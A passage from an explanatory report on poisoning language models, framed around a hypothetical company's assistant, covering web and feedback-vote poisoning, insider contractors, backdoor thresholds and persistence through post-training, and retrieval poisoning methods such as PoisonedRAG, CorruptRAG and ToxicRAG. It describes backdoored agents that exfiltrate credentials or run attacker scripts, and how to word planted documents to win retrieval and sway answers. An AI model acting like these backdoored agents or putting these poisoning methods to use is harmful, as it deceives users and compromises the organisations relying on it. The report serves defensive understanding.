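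Ordinary text from the feed had more mixed results. Between 0.1% and 50.8% got through, depending on which of three public pipelines Zhang and colleagues used. The text reads like technical documentation, and most of what the filters removed broke a rule that most words must contain a letter. The same rule removed genuine documentation even more often. Here too, the filters removed text because of its format, not its errors.

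The faulty code would also have to reach the filters. StarCoder2's data came from public code repositories, so the 93.6% applies only if somebody uploads the code to one, and serving it to a web crawler would not be enough. Common Crawl stored 14 pages from Poison Fountain's own feed in the first half of 2026, but its archive did not include the one independent site running Poison Fountain that the researchers checked.

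The clearest case of generated nonsense getting from a website into a training dataset comes from another tool, Nepenthes. This tarpit is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents from two 2025 crawls in FineWeb, a published training dataset. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages of the maze during those crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb. The page contained nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and the dataset's language filter had scored it as almost certainly English.

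One nonsensical page among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to change a model, and the researchers did not train one to check. But the page got from a private server into a published training dataset without anyone breaking into anything. Together with the comment estimate, this is strong evidence that attackers can poison web text without intrusion. It is weaker evidence that any particular company should worry, because a person who plants text on the web cannot choose who will use the model trained on it. Someone who wanted to mislead Brackwater's buyers about Tolland Seals would have to plant the text, wait for a developer to train a model on it, and hope that Brackwater bought that model, which thousands of other companies might also use.

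### The company's own training examples

Brackwater's helpdesk tickets are a more direct way to reach its buyers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that specialised systems, such as those in hospitals and banks, are more attractive targets than the big commercial models because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as "arguably more accessible" to attackers than pretraining.

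He et al. disagree, arguing that a company usually collects its own fine-tuning examples and that the set is small enough to check carefully. Access controls and encryption can keep outsiders away from internal data altogether.

The two positions are easier to reconcile once the attacker is specified. A stranger can comment on a blog but cannot open Brackwater's ticket archive, so for a stranger the web is the easier target. Tolland can add text to the archive by sending an email. If it sent five queries a week, it would have supplied the questions for about 250 tickets within a year, without the low odds of success that a web comment faces. It would still have no control over the clerk's answers, and Brackwater might notice 250 strange questions from one supplier among a few thousand tickets.

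Users can also influence training through their ratings if a company or developer trains on them. *FDI* (2024), an early study of this route, looked at coding assistants. Researchers studying these assistants had previously focused on attackers who planted bad code in public repositories and had overlooked user feedback.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how a user might get a model to learn a false statement using only prompts and votes. The user cannot write the model's replies, so they ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and give a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. Later training makes the model more likely to give replies that users liked. The random choice matters because the model must sometimes produce the falsehood for the attacker to upvote it, but if it always did, training could not make the falsehood more likely.

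In their main test, Hillel and colleagues invented an animal and trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the target question to each prompt. When the researchers let the attacker put false answers directly into the training set, the figure rose to 97%.

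The gap between 65% and 97% is a rough measure of how much inside access helps an attacker, and it widens when the model has to answer in its own words. When the attacker had direct access, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. When the attacker could only vote, the model went back to its original answers at ordinary volumes of poison, and it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings. Insecure code was an exception, as the standard amount of poisoning by votes led the model to write a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions. This may be because the model already knew the flawed pattern and the votes only had to make it more likely.

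These results come from small models that anyone can download, and a second training method produced a much weaker effect (11% on the multiple-choice questions). Commercial developers may also screen ratings in ways that outsiders can't test. If Brackwater trained on its users' votes, a temporary worker with a login could use this route, but Tolland couldn't because it has no login.

### Contractors and employees

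Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say the feasibility of this is "less well studied" than that of poisoning through the web. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) lists two similar routes: malicious insiders who add poisoned samples to a company's training process, and people who supply false labels during fine-tuning. IT Pro warns that the consequences for a business can quickly worsen if the attacker is an insider.

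The evidence behind these warnings is thin. They describe something that could plainly happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Souly and colleagues' experiments and Hillel and colleagues' test of direct access both start with an attacker who can already change the training data. They show what a dishonest contractor could achieve, but not how hard it would be to get the job or how often someone in the job would try. The evidence may be thin partly because a researcher can scan 181,857 public web pages for comment forms but cannot inspect the ticket archives of even a few hundred companies.

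That should not reassure Brackwater. Unlike a web commenter, the contractor who cleans its tickets can change both the questions and the answers, can see the other examples, and knows roughly when the next round of training will take place. The contractor also has permission to edit the tickets, so corrupting them involves no intrusion in the usual sense.

### When a break-in is still the means

Suppose instead that a thief steals the contractor's password and makes the same changes. This is conventional intrusion, although the model learns the same falsehoods. Brackwater's security team might notice the thief, because a login from a strange place at three in the morning could set off an alarm. They would have less reason to suspect the contractor, whose job includes editing tickets during working hours.

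An outsider has the most reason to break in when the target is one company's private training set. A rival with no connection to Brackwater would have trouble raising tickets, voting on replies or getting hired. IT Pro describes attackers who enter through a software flaw or a gap in access controls and then exploit training data for surveillance, competitive advantage or fraud. The scepticism of He and colleagues is most convincing in this case, because ordinary security measures do protect the data from this attacker.

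A thief who had got that far would also have simpler options. Changing a supplier's bank details might bring in money within days, while a poisoned ticket has no effect until the next training run and might not work even then. Poisoning would suit someone who wanted a lasting influence on the assistant's answers and was prepared to wait.

Carlini and colleagues mention that an attacker could hack a website on a dataset's list instead of buying an expired domain. The developer would then download poisoned data from that site, and neither the developer's logs nor Brackwater's would show an intruder.

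The evidence on access supports treating poisoning as distinct from intrusion. It is strongest for pretraining data, where researchers have measured several routes that need no break-in and traced one unwanted page into a released dataset. For a company's own examples, the evidence supports a more limited claim, close to Richard Werner's about memory poisoning, that an attacker needs access or influence. Access controls keep most strangers out of Brackwater's tickets, but the suppliers who write the questions and the contractor who edits the answers can already change their contents without breaking in.

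## How much poisoned training data changes a model, and whether later training removes it

Suppose the contractor who cleans Brackwater's tickets slips 50 false ones into a training set of 3,000, so that fewer than two examples in a hundred are false. The honest tickets may well outweigh a plain falsehood. But if each false ticket also contains a trigger, the model can learn the contractor's answers without losing anything it learned from the clerks' tickets.

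### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the replies in the training data. Once an attacker has added examples, the loss has two parts:

loss = − Σ(clean) log p(y | x) − Σ(poisoned) log p(y* | x + t)

Here x is a prompt, y is an honest reply, and p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that reply. A poisoned prompt also contains the trigger t, and y* is the reply the attacker wants. Each term grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the reply. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total, and nothing in the sum identifies which terms came from the attacker.

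If the contractor's tickets all recommend accepting a quotation whatever its price, but otherwise look like honest tickets about expensive quotations, the model can predict the false answers better only by predicting the honest ones worse. It will mostly follow whichever kind is more common. If every false ticket also contains an odd reference code that no honest ticket has, the model can reduce its loss on both kinds at once by recommending acceptance when it sees the code and otherwise answering as a clerk would.

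A model needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a theoretical analysis of classifiers, calls this "memorization capacity" and shows that some learning problems have too little of it for any backdoor to work. Large language models probably have enough, since they already store many rare facts.

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate:

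attack success rate = triggered test prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour ÷ all triggered test prompts

But a high rate is not enough, because an assistant that recommended every quotation would score 100% and Brackwater's buyers would notice within a morning. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) therefore adds a second condition, that the model's accuracy on clean inputs stays close to that of an unpoisoned model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, also count how often the attacker's behaviour appears without the trigger.

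Including clean examples in the training data helps the attacker keep a backdoor from misfiring on ordinary prompts. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date fell in 2026, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples over 161 runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor misfired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

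Adding clean data can even help poisoned examples teach a backdoor that they fail to teach by themselves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered prompts mentioning Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other prompts in German.

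Oddly, lists of numbers can pass on a habit of speaking German. Other researchers had already found that a model can pick up such traits from a copy of itself. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect of the clean data in an image classifier and in a model that learned obsolete names for birds, so the effect does not depend on this kind of transfer.

Their explanation is that two things always occur together in the poisoned data: the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). Nothing in the data shows which one goes with German. The clean lists show that the task does not, which leaves the name. A simple regression model gives the share of the behaviour, L, that a model should show when it meets the trigger in ordinary conversation:

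L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's initial resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set them at 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.

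The equation is only a sketch, and it does not explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean ones. It does correctly predict that unrelated clean data will not help the poisoned examples work. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

### How many documents it takes

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

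The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard training set had 20 tokens for every weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times.

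Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

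The two-part loss suggests why so much extra clean text made so little difference. Training on text that never contains the trigger does little to change what the model does after the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

To test whether the result held beyond gibberish, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that the training program processes before each adjustment of the weights. The model may need a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Poisoned documents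 scattered across the web would be spread across batches without any effort by the attacker.

Still, gibberish is easy to teach, and it would be of little use to someone who wanted Brackwater to approve Tolland Seals. A saboteur could use it to make the assistant useless whenever the trigger appeared, but not to make it give a convincing false answer. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

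A false belief is closer to what Tolland would want, and it doesn't need a trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) adds that such a model is not easy to recognise as corrupted.

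That share is larger than the one Souly and colleagues needed. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as their 250 documents contained. An untriggered falsehood might need more text because the dataset also contains accurate text about the same subject. There would be thousands of accurate pages about a common vaccine but perhaps only three or four about a small maker of pump seals, so a false claim about the pump-seal maker might need less text.

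### Whether later training removes it

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Poisoned web pages would matter much less if this later training removed whatever the attacker had planted.

The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, drew attention to the question of whether later training removes a backdoor. They trained models to misbehave on certain cues, such as the year stated in the prompt, and found that the behaviour survived safety training. Souly and colleagues note that it survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The result was worrying, but Hubinger's team installed the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning and did not show that an outsider could do the same by planting web pages.

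Souly and colleagues' own backdoors were less durable. When they continued training the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, its tendency to switch into German declined slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of further training. The model had at first sometimes switched languages after phrases that only resembled the trigger, and the clean training quickly corrected these mistakes. This helped the attacker, because for a while the backdoor still worked but was harder to set off by accident.

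Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers had taught versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after the trigger, and then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples were enough to cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's rate close to zero. The examples did not have to contain the trigger, but whoever chose them had to know that unexpected German was the problem.

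Zhan and colleagues tested the more usual case, in which a developer knows nothing about the backdoor. They installed a backdoor that made models send a file of passwords to an attacker after reading a certain comment in some code. The attack success rate was initially 100%. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples of ordinary programming tasks reduced it to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively. An attacker who supplies a whole model has more control than one who plants documents, but whether the behaviour survives later training matters in both cases.

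The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It removed almost none of what was left, and the three rates ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, where the trigger appeared early in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six prompts out of 100. The researchers could not explain the increase.

They do offer an explanation of what happens during fine-tuning. For one small step of clean training,

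backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η (G_backdoor · G_clean)

Each G is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the two gradients are perpendicular, their product is zero and clean training does not affect the backdoor. If the product is negative, improving the model at its ordinary work also weakens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues measured slightly negative values in all three models, which fits the decline they saw. But clean training weakens the backdoor only as a side effect, so it may well not remove it completely.

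### An agent poisoned from the start

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed planted text from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models only on clean data, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse replies chosen for safety, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The finished agent writes commands for a computer to run, and the backdoor was supposed to make it download and run a script from the attacker's website, which the attacker could rewrite after the agent was in use.

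The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a request from someone at that company. They gave the agent about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and ran each prompt 32 times. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

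| Model size (billions of weights) | Ordinary path, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figures suit an attacker who can wait for the trigger to appear many times and needs to succeed only once. The single-try figures are more relevant to one user making one request. Even so, a roughly 50% chance that an ordinary file path will make an agent run an attacker's script is alarming.

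The rare string gave much weaker, uneven results. If every try had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have come disproportionately from a minority of prompts. The share of prompts that did so also varied across the three training runs, from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Clean fine-tuning revealed the ordinary-path backdoor but did little to remove it. Before any post-training, the largest model produced the attacker's command on only 30.2% of prompts, because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. After training on the example conversations, it did so on 92.0%, and the two later stages hardly changed that rate. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have badly underestimated the danger.

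The usual tests of ability would not have raised suspicion either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, none of the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in response to ordinary command-line requests without a trigger.

The effect depended heavily on how the poison was worded. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. When the documents showed the behaviour in a conversation between a user and an assistant, the largest model's 32-try rate for the ordinary path was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces one pattern of conversation with another but does not contradict what the model has learned as fact.

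This attack also used far more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues' did, about 500,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Hu and colleagues used fewer in further tests with the rare string and the largest model. With 50,000 documents, the 32-try rate fell to 0.8%. With 2,500, it was 1.4%, and the single-try rate was 0.07%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the slight increase from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably not meaningful.

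They also ran five tests with only 250 documents, covering both triggers and several model sizes. After post-training, the success rate was zero in all five, so 250 documents are not always enough to backdoor a finished product. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour before any post-training.

### When instruction training removes a preference

Graf and colleagues also trained models on the poison they had studied, with more reassuring results. They planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

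When 0.1% of the tokens were poison, pretraining shifted this preference by about 20 percentage points at every model size. Training on clean instructions then removed much of the shift, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40%. The 709-million-weight model kept 0.9 of 20.7 points (about 4%) and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0 (about 14%), a difference that could easily be noise.

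Graf and colleagues found that more of the poison's effect disappeared as models grew, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger. The kind of behaviour probably explains some of this difference. Model size does not, since the two studies tested overlapping ranges. A preference for Boeing has no trigger and can affect any question about aircraft, so general training in how to answer questions may well weaken it. A rule about one kind of file path affects only prompts that contain the path, so clean training data may hardly affect it.

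The two groups also used different kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted 40 question-and-answer pairs for each contest between companies, and their larger training sets must have repeated each pair thousands of times. Hu and colleagues had an AI model write half a million documents that varied in subject and style. A model trained on a claim in so many contexts may be better able to apply it in a new one. The form of the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues got weak results from acted-out conversations, which were examples of how to answer, as was most of Graf and colleagues' poison. But neither group varied all these factors separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

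The measurements are not directly comparable either. Graf and colleagues calculated an average shift in probability, while Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 replies contained the command. A small shift in probability could look much more serious under the second measure, because each prompt has 32 chances to produce the command.

Graf and colleagues' results at lower poisoning rates fit the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. When 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the smallest model's preference shifted by 3.0 points and the largest model's by 11.2. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text, so the same share amounted to about 520,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest.

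All these models are small by commercial standards. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the largest models, but their evidence covers only models of up to 4 billion weights, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison. A cautious developer should assume that some backdoors will survive ordinary post-training, but not that the effect of every biased web comment will.

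### What transfers to a few thousand tickets

Several groups have tested fine-tuning sets about the size of Brackwater's. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, much as a company might, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the model switch to German more than 80% of the time. Adding a hundred times as much clean data had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger.

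Two smaller studies give similar or lower figures. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. It reports a threshold of 23 poisoned examples for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion, with no visible loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

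Pallakonda and colleagues needed many more poisoned examples. None of their models learned the backdoor from fewer than 750, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at around 1,000. Their task was probably harder, because the model had to add an exact command to its normal work. The trigger was also a year in a place where every prompt contained some year, which is much harder to single out than a strange word that appears nowhere else.

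Brackwater therefore has no single safe limit on the number of poisoned examples, though for an obvious trigger and a simple response the threshold is probably in the dozens. Fine-tuning settings also matter. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Near the threshold, chance can matter just as much. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The runs' final training losses were almost identical, so an engineer watching the loss would have seen nothing wrong.

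If Brackwater trained its assistant on buyers' votes, by contrast, an attacker might need to poison a substantial share of them. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked for requests in general.

These figures apply better to the contractor than to Tolland, because the attacker in the fine-tuning experiments could write both the prompt and the reply. Of the two, only the contractor can do that. A reference code in every email from Tolland could become a trigger only if the clerks consistently answered those emails differently from others. Otherwise, the model would have nothing unusual to associate with the code.

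Brackwater should not rely on later training with clean tickets to undo the contractor's poisoning. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, it took about 100,000 clean examples to bring the success rate of a fine-tuned backdoor close to zero. Brackwater collects a few thousand tickets a year, so gathering that many would take decades. A backdoor already present in the model it buys might also survive, since Zhan and colleagues did not remove theirs with 5,000 clean examples.

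Testing a suspicious batch of tickets by itself could also mislead, because a model trained only on that batch might look harmless while the same tickets might still plant a backdoor when mixed with the rest. Brackwater's legitimate tickets have the same subject and format as the contractor's but lack the reference code, and this kind of contrasting data strengthened the backdoors in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

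The contractor's 50 tickets could therefore be enough if they contain a distinctive code and teach one simple response. If they only state that Tolland Seals holds a valid certificate, the published thresholds are a poor guide, because most of those experiments used a trigger. The result would then probably depend on how many honest tickets give the correct status of Tolland's certificate.

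## How false documents in a company's knowledge base change its answers

Tolland Seals can more easily change what Brackwater's assistant reports about its certificate by editing its own page on the supplier portal. Tolland doesn't have to wait for a training run or outnumber the genuine tickets. But the edit works only if the search picks that page out of everything in the store and the model answers from it, even if another document contradicts it.

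### From a question to an answer

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the work of retrieval begins before anyone asks a question. Software first splits each document into passages. Their length is a compromise, because a long passage may bury the relevant sentence and a short one may leave out the context that explains it. A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

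When a buyer types a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The retriever, the program that does the searching, compares it with the vector of every passage:

score = similarity(vector of the question, vector of the passage)

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The retriever ranks the passages by score and keeps the top *k*, a number the system's engineers choose. Some systems use another model to re-rank a shortlist. The software then puts the *k* passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

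Suppose *k* is 3 and a Brackwater buyer asks whether Tolland Seals holds a valid pressure certificate. Tolland has just added an entry with a false expiry date to its portal page. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank before the false entry | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolland's new entry: certificate valid until December (false) | 0.91 | – | 1 |
| Quality team's note: Tolland's certificate lapsed in January | 0.86 | 1 | 2 |
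| Policy: pressure parts must come from certified suppliers | 0.78 | 2 | 3 |
| Tolland's company profile | 0.74 | 3 | 4 |
| Minutes of a meeting about late deliveries from Tolland | 0.61 | 4 | 5 |

The false entry ranks first because its wording is closest to the question. The score does not depend on whether a passage is true or who wrote it. The company profile drops out of the top three, and the model now receives one passage saying the certificate is valid and another saying it has lapsed.

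If Tolland had added three similar entries, with scores of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88, they would have taken all three places. The quality team's note would still be in the store, but the model would not receive it.

### What a planted document has to do

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text must rank among the top *k* results for the attacker's target question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. They test the generation condition by giving a model only the planted text, because a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other retrieved texts. Tolland's entry meets the retrieval condition, but the quality team's note may keep it from changing the answer.

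To change an answer, a planted text must resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must also lead the model to give the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer as fact. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part can repeat the question. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can adjust the wording to raise the text's similarity score further.

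Their experiments confirm that neither part is enough on its own. When they planted only copies of the question, the retriever returned nearly all of them, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. When they planted text optimised only to steer a model, the retriever returned none of it and the success rate was 2%. False statements without the question succeeded 69% of the time, because about half of them were similar enough to the question for the retriever to find.

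### Five planted texts per question

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) describes PoisonedRAG as the first systematic attack of this kind. Zou and colleagues tested it on three public collections of questions, each with its own store of documents. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia, HotpotQA has about 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8.8 million from the web. They took 100 questions with definite answers from each collection, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five short texts per question. The system retrieved five texts at a time.

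Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave it between 88% and 98% of the time. In these tests, the attacker could not read the store, query the language model or examine the retriever.

A larger knowledge base offered little protection. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time on the Natural Questions set when the researchers planted the same number of texts among 21 million Wikipedia passages. Souly and colleagues found something similar in training data, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. The reason is simpler for retrieval, because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question, and the millions of passages about other subjects rank far below the top five.

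However, the set-up also favoured the attacker because five planted texts could fill all five places, often leaving the model no genuine passage to answer from. When the researchers raised *k* above five, the system retrieved genuine passages again and the success rate fell. The researchers also asked each question in exactly the words the attacker had prepared for. The attack succeeded less often against agents that could search several times, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections.

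### One planted document among honest ones

Tolland could put five entries about its certificate on the portal, but a clerk might find that suspicious. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore limits the attacker to one text per question. In the attack, called CorruptRAG, that text describes the correct answer as out of date and the false one as the latest information, which can lead the model to discount the accurate passages.

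Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, expanded this into a longer story. Their planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. In the Tolland case, the document might say that the certificate lapsed in January and then describe a reinspection that never took place.

They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of the same three collections. ToxicRAG succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. When they restricted PoisonedRAG to one document per question, it succeeded only 22–46% of the time, so much of its original success evidently came from displacing genuine passages.

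However, Lu and colleagues didn't search the full collections. For Natural Questions, they indexed at most 127 honest passages along with all 100 planted documents, so nearly half the store was planted. On average, nearly half of the retrieved passages were planted too, though only one planted document concerned each question. The MS-MARCO test, with 9,139 honest passages, is closer to a real company's store, and its attack success rates were the lowest. The questions also differ between collections, so the size of the store may not fully explain the lower rates. When the researchers enlarged the HotpotQA store to as many as 100,000 honest documents, ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than CorruptRAG's.

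Korn's experiment is a better guide to what one document can do. Korn planted one passage for each of 921 questions in the full Natural Questions store and used GPT-5-mini, a more recent model, throughout. Some passages were plain false statements written like encyclopedia entries, with no attempt to make the retriever more likely to select them. Others were CorruptRAG texts that began with the question.

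Korn also compared four system designs. A plain system searches once and answers from the top ten passages. An agentic system can search again with different words. In a debating system, separate copies of the model each read one passage and then debate the answer. A recursive system writes small programs to sort through about 2,600 passages. The last two columns of the table below cover only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which the planted passage reached the model.

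| Design | Plain false passage reached the model | Plain passage changed the answer | CorruptRAG passage changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 61.5% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | about 61.5% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debating | about 61.5% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | about 94.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

CorruptRAG passages reached the model almost every time. The debating system's results are hard to interpret because the system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn cannot tell whether the recursive system resisted the attack because it reasoned better or because it had many more unpoisoned passages.

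The two conditions make these results easier to understand:

chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance of swaying the answer once retrieved

In a plain system, a plain false passage is retrieved 61.5% of the time and succeeds in 49.3% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 30%. If the retriever had found every such passage, the rate would have been about 49%. The CorruptRAG text reached 82%, so better retrieval accounts for roughly 19 points of the improvement and more persuasive wording for about 33. Korn likewise concludes that wording explains most of the gap in three of the four designs.

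Korn also meant the plain passages to represent honest mistakes, such as an outdated policy, so the 49% is relevant to Rob T. Lee's argument about bad records. A wrong statement that nobody planted can mislead a plain system about half the time when the retriever finds it, even though the same search usually finds a correct statement too.

Before the attack, at least one of the top ten passages for every question in Korn's test contained the right answer, but Brackwater may have only one note about Tolland's certificate, or none. On the other hand, the attacker in these experiments knew both the question and the right answer. Tolland could guess what buyers ask about it, but a stranger would find it harder to guess what Brackwater's staff ask about their own business.

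Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained the attacker's wording, and checking by hand changed the results by no more than eight percentage points. But an answer can also mention a false claim in order to reject it, which is more likely when the model has honest passages to compare it with. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and found the false answer in 60 of the replies. Another model, used as a judge, classified only 35 of those replies as endorsing the false answer and nine as unclear. Korn's figures avoid most of this problem because Korn used a model to judge meaning and excluded replies that reached the correct answer.

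### What splitting and rephrasing do to the attack

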